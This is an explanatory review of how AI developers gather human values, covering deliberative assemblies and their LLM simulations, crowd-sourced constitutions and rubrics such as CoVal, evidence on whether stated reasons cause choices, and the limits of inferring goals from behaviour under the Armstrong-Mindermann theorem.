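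People may understand one another better without agreeing, and Flechtner uses an index designed to detect this. Participants rate arguments about the issue and rank the policy options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the arguments correlate and how closely their rankings of the options correlate. Then

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

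If two residents' ratings of the arguments correlate at 0.8 but their rankings correlate at only 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and the index is −0.2. If discussion raises the second correlation to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6. Two people who reject each other's arguments and conclusions can also score highly, because their disagreement about policy follows from their disagreement about reasons. In the assemblies, the index rose by an average of 0.099, so the average gap shrank by about 0.05.

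Evidence on whether the changes last is thinner. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed up the American participants about a year later and found that their voting still differed from the control group's. They attribute this to greater interest in politics, so the difference doesn't establish that people kept their new opinions on each policy. If those opinions fade because people forget the evidence, the opinions they held at the end of the event are still the better informed ones. But if they fade because people were only going along with the group, they were never considered views. Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by reminding participants of the evidence a year later and asking again.

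### Predicting the change with a language model

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce the Korean panel. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. The agents answered the question, read summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated for three rounds in groups of six. In a control condition, each agent wrote its contributions without seeing the other agents' contributions. The table shows the share favouring construction among those who chose a side.

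| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 31–49% |
| After writing alone | – | 28–49% |

Information moved five of the six models away from construction but moved the real panel slightly towards it. After the debate, a majority of each model's agents favoured stopping, although all six models could correctly state the panel's recommendation when asked directly. The agents' final positions were similar whether or not they had seen one another's arguments. Fewer agents changed sides when a counterargument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no source. When the label attributed it to the agent's own previous turn, between 81% and 93% changed sides.

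Groups of language models also start out too similar. In 1,980 runs on the assemblies' topics, Flechtner found that agents were on average about a third as far apart as people, and moved slightly further apart during discussion. Giving agents distinct outlooks based on real participants' answers made them more varied than people, but didn't improve the index in this small trial. The models' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, so a convincing transcript is poor evidence that a simulation is accurate.

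Neither study tested Leike's full proposal, because neither trained a model on recorded deliberations. Jang and colleagues gave their agents only five facts about each person and three rounds of debate, whereas the panel had three days with experts and moderators. Training might fix some of these failures, but a trained model would also have to be more accurate than assuming that deliberation changes nothing. For the Korean panel, that assumption would have missed the final result by 2.2 percentage points, while the best of the six models missed it by 10.

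## Finding the values behind choices in people's stated reasons

People spend much of a deliberation giving one another reasons. Researchers can collect reasons much more easily by asking people to explain each choice as they make it.

People's stated reasons are useful because a choice alone fits too many explanations. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a universal basic income would help the economy, and an annotator prefers response A to response B. A is longer, cites studies, covers both sides, sounds friendlier and gives no verdict. Any one of these five differences, or any combination of them, could explain her choice, which makes 31 possible explanations. If she writes that she wants evidence from real trials, a developer can look for such evidence in new responses, including those on other subjects. Other people can also read her reason and object to it, which is hard to do with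 a reward model's score.

### Early methods

Three methods from 2024 turned what people said or chose into written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic started with the statements that participants submitted on Polis. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two opinion groups that agreed with it:

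consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it, at 0.72. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

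Anthropic trained one model on these principles and another on its own principles, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. The principles made a difference, although the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed them. Participants also gave rules without saying why they wanted them, and some rules, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", were too vague to guide anyone.

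Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked backwards from choices. Their method looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the annotators' decisions:

1. A language model sees two responses and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. The software groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
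4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and decides which response it favours, if either.
5. The software ranks the principles by how many choices they get right minus how many they get wrong, and keeps the top few. It drops any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

To check that the principles carried information, the researchers reversed all the human choices in a dataset, so that a language model's default preferences would lead to wrong predictions. GPT-4o reproduced 66% of new reversed choices when given principles drawn from 65 others, compared with 27% without the principles. The principles brought no improvement on the original choices, because the model's preferences already resembled the annotators'.

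These principles are guesses about why the annotators chose as they did, because nobody asked them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists can fit the same data equally well, and that a principle can match choices without anyone having followed it. For example, a principle to prefer "overly lengthy" responses matched 57% to 58% of the choices it applied to in two large datasets, though few annotators would give that as their reason.

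For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot built on GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should answer contentious questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to in such a situation. When someone replied with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when they had acted on it. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

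To compare the values, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a character moves from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the character had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, so a value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. One value, from a woman who had considered an abortion herself, rose in this ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

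About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair. The stories are the weak point, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the votes may partly measure how persuasively GPT-4 writes. A test of whether the values generalise is also hard to interpret. Participants approved of cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but the cards could also be so agreeable that people would approve of them for any question.

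### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In August 2025, OpenAI published its study of participants living in 19 countries. Overall, they agreed about 80% of the time with the model that ranked responses by the Model Spec, but agreement varied by topic. It was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

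OpenAI warns that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's existing preferences, as it did in the tests by Findeis and colleagues. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much the Spec adds.

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranking model then applied the revised Spec, and the researchers kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' input and proposed changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written justifications supported, contradicted or didn't address each proposal.

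The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, such as the importance participants would attach to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read comments from a million people. Both versions also derive a general rule from judgments about particular responses, and many rules can fit the same judgments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and postponed or rejected others, without first checking the final wording with participants.

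### CoVal

The same participants also supplied criteria for good responses, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released in the *CoVal* dataset in January 2026. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria and rated them from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left about 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts. Each prompt therefore has its own rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet.

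The full version keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15 per prompt, even when they conflict. For the core version, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four that were highly rated and compatible. For the question about basic income, the core criteria are evidence from real trials, thorough pros and cons, a discussion of incentives to work, and no suggestion that poorer people are lazy.

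A response's core score is simply the share of the criteria it meets. In the full version, each criterion that a response meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest achievable sum. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only slightly more. With invented ratings, three criteria might contribute as follows:

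| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both sides | 6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Explains the history of the idea | 10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Takes a firm position | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

The best achievable sum is 22. A response that does all three things gets 12, or 55% of that. Participants didn't see one another's written criteria, so each of these has only its author's rating. Under this rule, one enthusiastic author can therefore count for almost as much as 16 people who are moderately in favour.

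The score is a sum of separate criteria, so critics can remove one they reject and recompute it. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one OpenAI model met two of the four core criteria and another met all four. One criterion was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. If someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't urge this removes it, the second model still leads, meeting all three remaining criteria while the first meets two.

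To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 297 of them new to the study. For 140 of the prompts, participants ranked the crowd's original favourite, a version that a language model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version it had rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, and this held for both newcomers and the people who had written the criteria. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, the scores matched that order on about 75% of pairs.

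### Why the two figures differ

Disagreement between raters limits how well any single score can predict individuals. Imagine that 70% of people prefer one response in every pair and 30% prefer the other, so that two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A perfect score would always pick the majority's favourite, so it would match the crowd on every pair, but it would still be wrong about 30% of individuals. The ceiling for predicting individuals is therefore 70%. A score that picks the majority's favourite on only 75% of pairs would be right about individuals

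0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

of the time. One score can thus produce both of CoVal's figures. In this example, 60% is halfway between guessing and the best possible result, so it is a better performance than it looks. If people agreed with one another more often, the ceiling would be higher and the same 60% would be less impressive.

There are two reasons for caution about the 75%. First, on the four responses in the original study, the full rubrics matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core rubrics on 58%, even though participants had written the criteria after reading those responses. The two studies used different kinds of responses, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 75%. Second, a model had rewritten one response in the follow-up specifically to meet the criteria, which may have made the crowd's favourite easier to identify.

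Even a simple rule that prefers overly long responses was right 57% to 58% of the time in other datasets, so a fair test would compare CoVal with a length rule on the same responses. CoVal's criteria also apply only to the prompt they were written for. The test covered new people and new responses, but not new questions. To cover those, someone would have to collect more criteria or infer broader principles from the existing ones.

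### One word for several values

Broad principles cover more cases, but people can agree on the words and mean different things by them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied 1,500 people's descriptions, from the PRISM dataset, of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

The people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted the AI system to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed claims. Many wanted it to admit when it was unsure. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and a few of these complained about political correctness. If a user asks whether a fashionable diet works, a response that reports only the medical consensus satisfies people who trust experts but may look like censorship to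 those who want unpopular views. A survey that asked only whether AI should be truthful would miss these differences, because nearly all of them would say yes.

The percentages are approximate because coding such answers requires judgment. Two human coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But other researchers have found similar distinctions. *PRISM-X* (2026) separates wanting an AI system that doesn't lie from wanting factual accuracy, open admission of uncertainty or multiple viewpoints. In the moral graph, "honesty" can become separate cards about matching claims to the evidence, avoiding misunderstandings and speaking from the heart.

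Asking people what they would look for in a response reveals such differences. CoVal's criteria record this for one prompt at a time, and values cards record it for a type of situation. An organiser who uses general principles could ask participants to apply each one to a few difficult cases before counting their votes for it as agreement.

### Whether stated reasons cause choices

Even a specific reason may have had nothing to do with the choice. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with moral statements. A slip of paper glued to the questionnaire then came off without their noticing and exposed reversed versions of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers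 asked participants to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. People noticed more often when their opinions were strong, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when their original rating was at the end of the scale.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with 50 people who were comparing AI responses. The page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected 200 times, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, called the rejected response, which was full of errors, "specific and accurate".

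Some participants may have forgotten an unfamiliar text they cared little about, since the page didn't show the two responses side by side. Some of their justifications fitted the response they had originally chosen. Both experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, so a convincing reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice. The experiments don't establish how often people's reasons for their real choices are wrong.

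Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined real choices in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 rated responses from PRISM. Length was the measured feature most strongly associated with ratings, although the survey had never asked about it. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The reasons people gave were almost unrelated to length or other measurable features (standardised coefficients below 0.05), but were closely related to how those people rated the chosen response on the quality they named (coefficient 0.55).

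These findings fit together if length affects people's impressions. Readers also rated longer responses as more factual and informative, so someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be describing her impression correctly without realising that length helped to create it. A developer who trains on her choices will then get longer responses. To act on her stated reason instead, the developer needs a way to measure whether a response really is informative. However, the evidence is correlational, and participants gave their reasons and ratings at the same time, so one may have influenced the other.

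People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Their general priorities, such as factuality or creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave it. But none of this helped much in predicting individual choices. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points from a baseline of 65.8%, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of what people in general prefer.

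An experiment could test whether a stated reason caused a choice by changing only the feature the person named. If she says she chose a response because it cited studies, researchers could remove the citations, keep the length and tone the same, and have her or similar people choose again. CoVal's rewritten responses come close to this, but rewriting a response to meet a criterion can also make it longer or more careful.

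Developers who want to predict people's choices need to know what causes them, but developers who are writing rules can use a stated reason that had no effect on the choice, as long as the person stands by it. For example, someone might be annoyed to learn that an answer's length swayed her and still want chatbots to be judged on their evidence. To count as one of her values, the reason also has to last, which developers can test by seeing whether she gives it again.

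There is some evidence that people give similar importance to the same reasons across conversations. Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and compared how important the participant rated each reason in each half. The correlations between the halves ranged from 0.55 to 0.76. Part of this consistency comes from people who rate everything high or low, and with that removed, the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Estimates of how much each measurable feature influenced a participant had an average correlation of only 0.02, mainly because six conversations are too few to estimate them.

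### What happens to minority criteria

Readers usually expect a list of principles to be short and consistent, and making it so means removing something. One CoVal prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its full rubric has one criterion that the response should include relevant Islamic context and another that it should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core rubric includes a criterion about mentioning gender equality but neither of these, so its readers would not know that anyone had disagreed about religion.

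Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their self-selected panel. They also found that the two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so pruning reduced accuracy only slightly on the responses they tested. This is weak reassurance for minorities, because all three responses started from the crowd's favourite and might not have differed on what a minority cared about.

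Averaging can hide disagreement even in the full version, as it can in a reward model. If half of the participants rate a criterion 10 and the other half rate it −10, the criterion has no effect on the score. But the dataset still includes the individual ratings, so a researcher can look for such splits.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority votes silence minority perspectives by treating disagreement as noise. Some disagreement is noise, though. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, each judged by three people, and accepts that a lone dissenter may have misread the post. It hypothesizes that reward models also silence minority values.

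Anthropic's consensus score protects minorities from some unwelcome rules, because a group that rejects a statement lowers that statement's score, but it doesn't help them get their own rules adopted. A statement with 90% support in the smaller group and 30% in the larger one scores 0.27, far below the cut-off. The moral graph omits conflicts that participants could not resolve, about 4% of cases, leaving them to the model's discretion.

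Merging similar criteria also affects how much weight each idea gets. Anthropic combined repeated ideas because participants might have submitted the same one without seeing that others already had, and counting it several times would give it arbitrary weight. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), by contrast, uses a language model to write criteria from the standpoint of several roles and removes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that agreement between roles can be a sign of importance. For a public consultation, it would be better to merge similar wording and record how many people, and which groups, asked for each criterion.

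Some conflicts also disappear when each criterion includes the conditions under which it applies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI system should do by default and what it should do on request. Of the 15% of respondents who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. A chatbot that sounds like a machine unless the user asks otherwise could satisfy many people on both sides. It would not satisfy those who fear that human-like AI will replace human relationships, because they also object to how other people's chatbots behave.

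## Whether behaviour alone can show what people value

People explain few of their choices, and sometimes explain them wrongly. Records of behaviour are far more plentiful. A city can count how many residents drive into the centre, and a company can log which chatbot replies its users copy. Many economists and computer scientists hold that an observer with enough records of someone's choices and a good model of human error can work out what that person is trying to achieve. Their critics reply that every choice depends both on a goal and on how well the person pursues it, and that observing choices can't separate the two. If the critics are right, anyone who infers values from behaviour must get assumptions about human error from a source other than that behaviour, and those assumptions partly determine which values they find.

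### The case for inferring goals from choices

In the 1930s and 1940s the economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. An economist can then look for cycles in her revealed preferences to check whether any stable ranking explains all her purchases.

Suppose a woman spends £10 a week on cake and fruit. In the first week a cake costs £2 and a portion of fruit £1, and she buys 4 cakes and 2 portions of fruit. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys 2 cakes and 4 portions of fruit. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only £8. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers each basket to the other, so no fixed ranking can explain them if she would rather have more than less.

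People with many different goals could pass such a test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a version for people who also decide how much information to gather before they choose. Failing the test means that no one who weighs costs and benefits in the assumed way could have made those choices. If the choices pass, the method returns a set of possible goals and information costs that explain the data equally well.

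Computer scientists call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an AI system learns to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that perform well. A reward function is usually a much shorter description than a copy of what people do, and it can guide a machine in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

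Real people make mistakes, so most methods assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always:

P(action) = exp(α × value of the action) / (sum of exp(α × value) over all available actions)

At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with α times the value as the score. So she chooses cake over fruit equally often whether cake is worth 1 point more and α is 1, or cake is worth half a point more and α is 2.

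The formula treats errors as random, but many human errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and colleagues therefore infer the goal and the error together. Their model allows for false beliefs and for discounting that can make people choose an apple a week ahead but a chocolate bar on the day.

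Evans and colleagues tested their model on an invented character who walks around a small map looking for lunch. In two of three episodes she ends up at a doughnut shop, and in the third she reaches a vegetarian café by a long route that avoids a doughnut shop. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the third episode as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who knows she would give in. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

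With a margin of error of 7 points, 54% is compatible with an even split. The character also has no real preferences, so the experiment can only show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. It does show that an observer with a specific theory of error can reach a sensible conclusion that they would miss by only counting choices.

Errors can even make goals easier to infer. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole no matter which of the two rewards beyond it is larger, so an observer can't tell from her path which one she prefers. An overly optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. An observer who knows about this optimism therefore learns more about her preferences than about the rational person's.

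### The Armstrong-Mindermann theorem

All these methods start with some idea of how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without one. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function, R, which contains her goals, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy is a list of what she would do in every situation. The planner therefore includes all her skill, biases and weaknesses. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) equals the policy she actually follows.

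Imagine someone who eats cake every night although there is fruit in the house. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and plans well | 1 | 0 | Chooses the highest reward |
| She values her health but is weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Gives in to whatever is tempting |
| She hates cake and chooses against her goals | −1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest reward |

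The theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π, let p be a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R.

More observation can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. That includes what the woman would do if cake doubled in price, if her doctor warned her about it, or if a friend offered to lock it away.

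Nobody would take most of these planners seriously, and scientists usually deal with such excess by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this makes things worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- **No goals.** The reward is zero for everything, and the planner produces her behaviour regardless.
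- **Perfect success.** The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- **Perfect failure.** The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour is 10,000 characters long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair also reproduces her behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than that. Each absurd pair is that same program plus a few lines, so it is close to the minimum length. A realistic pair must contain more, because it also specifies which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include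 the size of each effect.

An AI system that adopted one of the absurd pairs would be useless or harmful. The first pair gives it no reason to help her. The second implies that she never makes mistakes, and the third implies that everything she does is a mistake.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a realistic pair of planner and reward function from one with both reversed. If the first pair explains a person's behaviour, so does a pair in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner flips the sign back before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the length of the program.

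Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic pairs are more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct answer has the shortest name. The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture about realistic pairs, and it is enough by itself to damage the case for inferring values from behaviour alone.

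A wrong guess about what someone values can cause large regret, which is the difference between the best result an assistant could have achieved for her and the result it did achieve, measured by her true goals. Suppose the assistant can either fill the woman's fridge with cake or empty it. If she likes cake, filling it is worth 1 and emptying it −1, and if she hates cake the values are reversed. A wrong choice then causes a regret of 2. Tossing a coin causes an average regret of 1 whether she likes cake or hates it, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret, and behaviour alone can't rule that function out.

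### How much the observer must assume

The theorem assumes that the observer knows nothing about how people plan, but people know a good deal about one another. Parents can tell that a toddler who drops a spoon wanted to keep it, and friends often agree about who has a drinking problem. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share normative assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They also grant that existing methods work well on many clearly defined problems. The theorem therefore shows only that the data can't supply everything needed to infer values, not that inferring them is impossible.

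The assumption that a person plans in the same way in similar situations seems natural but rules out very little, since both someone who always pursues her goals and someone who always pursues their opposite satisfy it. Assuming that people come reasonably close to achieving their goals rules out much more, including the possibility that a woman who eats cake every night hates it. But it also counts against the explanation that she is weak-willed, which many people would consider quite plausible. An observer who assumes that people are nearly rational will tend to conclude that they want what they choose.

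More specific assumptions can help more, but they can also do more damage. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumed that her only weakness was impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the paper so that she could write it again.

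An assumption that is almost right can still mislead. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises two theoretical results. First, assuming noisy rationality reliably leads to the best policy only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who gives in to temptation on most nights doesn't meet that condition. Second, when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost unlimited error in the inferred goals.

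### Learning how people err

Researchers could avoid choosing a theory of error by watching people pursue goals that are already known. If a chess player wants to win, her losing moves show how she errs, and an observer can use that to infer her goals elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested the idea on twelve kinds of simulated agent, including impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. The agents moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. The researchers inferred each agent's goals from its behaviour, computed the best plan for those goals, and measured how much of the available reward the plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the walls had changed. The last column gives the result for the agent that made no errors.

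| Method | Reward earned, average of twelve agents | Moves predicted, error-free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no errors | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and goals together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

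The last row is an experimental example of the theorem. The method with the fewest assumptions predicted the agent's moves best but recovered almost nothing about its goals. A company that judged models of its users only by how well they predicted clicks would have chosen this method.

Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner from known goals worked better than assuming the wrong theory, but their neural network model of the planner was imprecise. For the error-free agent, the network obtained 86.9% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact model of that agent's planning. They concluded that methods would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

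Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to infer goals directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, using many examples in which both behaviour and goals are known. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the arm in the demonstrations only reached towards the target and never touched the object. A system trained on the inferred goals covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true goals. Methods that imitate behaviour made no progress. The approach also worked for arms that consistently reached for the wrong place, provided the error was regular enough to reverse. It can therefore handle the robot equivalent of someone who always chooses against her goals, if the training data include such behaviour along with the true goals.

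Both studies used simulated behaviour, and both methods work only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in new tasks as in the training tasks. Shah and colleagues doubt that people do this across very different tasks. For example, someone can be patient at chess but impatient with food. Suitable training data is also hard to find for the choices that matter most, because nobody knows for certain what any group of people truly wants when it comes to food, careers or religion.

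### Speech and mental models

The simplest reply to the theorem is that the woman can say what her goals are, but this helps only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say about their goals. If she says every morning that she wishes she had eaten fruit, most people will decide that she is weak-willed. But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. A planner that makes her eat cake against her goals could also make her lie about them. The observer's assumption is modest, and people rely on it all the time, but applying it to every explanation is risky, because people in the experiments defended choices they had never made.

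An observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand against Bob and stays in the game. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her move is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it differ. One could read the code of a computer program to see its calculations, but to do this for a human brain, researchers would have to know which activity represents Bob's cards and which represents his confidence.

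Armstrong's later research programme builds on this idea. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their own minds while holding everything else constant, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". Short questions that don't push people into unusual states of mind would reveal these preferences. People's preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences, raise or lower the weight of the others. Armstrong aims to combine them all into a single utility function, which assigns a numerical score to every possible state of the world.

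Suppose the woman's wish for cake has an invented weight of 5 and her wish to be healthy a weight of 4, so that her wish for cake is stronger. If she also wishes that she cared less about cake, with a weight of 2, the weight on cake falls to 3 and her wish to be healthy becomes the stronger one. The programme gets around the theorem because it uses mental processes as well as behaviour. It still depends on the normative assumption that these mental comparisons are what should count as her preferences.

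So far the programme has shown that such a procedure can be written down. Armstrong's worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, applies it to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. The robot dislikes seeing any object move along the belt, but it has no preference between having an egg on the belt and having it elsewhere. To fill this gap, the procedure gives both situations the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get a positive value, which Armstrong calls odd. A meta-preference that only the sorting bins should matter then removes these values. The example does not test whether researchers can find partial preferences in a real person, because Armstrong specified the robot's partial preferences himself.

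*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, by a sympathetic critic, invokes the "bitter lesson" that general learning methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat rules researchers design by hand. Schwarzer and colleagues say their results support it. But their method had the correct goals to learn from, and Armstrong doubts that a complete set exists for people. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he says there is no "true essence of human value" to find. People have pieces of values that fit familiar situations, and he thinks how well anyone can extend them to new ones is mostly an experimental question.

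### What recent results add

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions fit an expert's behaviour, even when the observer knows both the behaviour and the expert's planner perfectly. Suppose someone gains 5 extra points each time she enters the kitchen and loses 5 each time she leaves. If she values later points as much as earlier ones and always leaves eventually, every plan has the same total as before. Her behaviour therefore stays the same, and an observer can't detect the bonus from it.

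Observers can reduce this uncertainty by watching the same person in different environments. That makes it less serious than the uncertainty Armstrong and Mindermann describe, where the planner is unknown and varying the environment doesn't help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results, the inferred rewards will work in a new environment even when the observer can't identify them fully.

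People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film-watcher who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They prove that an observer who assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero can learn which genre is best for her, but not how much better it is. If thrillers are worth 10 to her, her viewing history could be the same whether comedies are worth 9 or 1. If she instead settles into noisy rationality, and the observer knows how noisy her choices are, the observer can gradually learn the sizes of the gaps from how often she chooses each genre.

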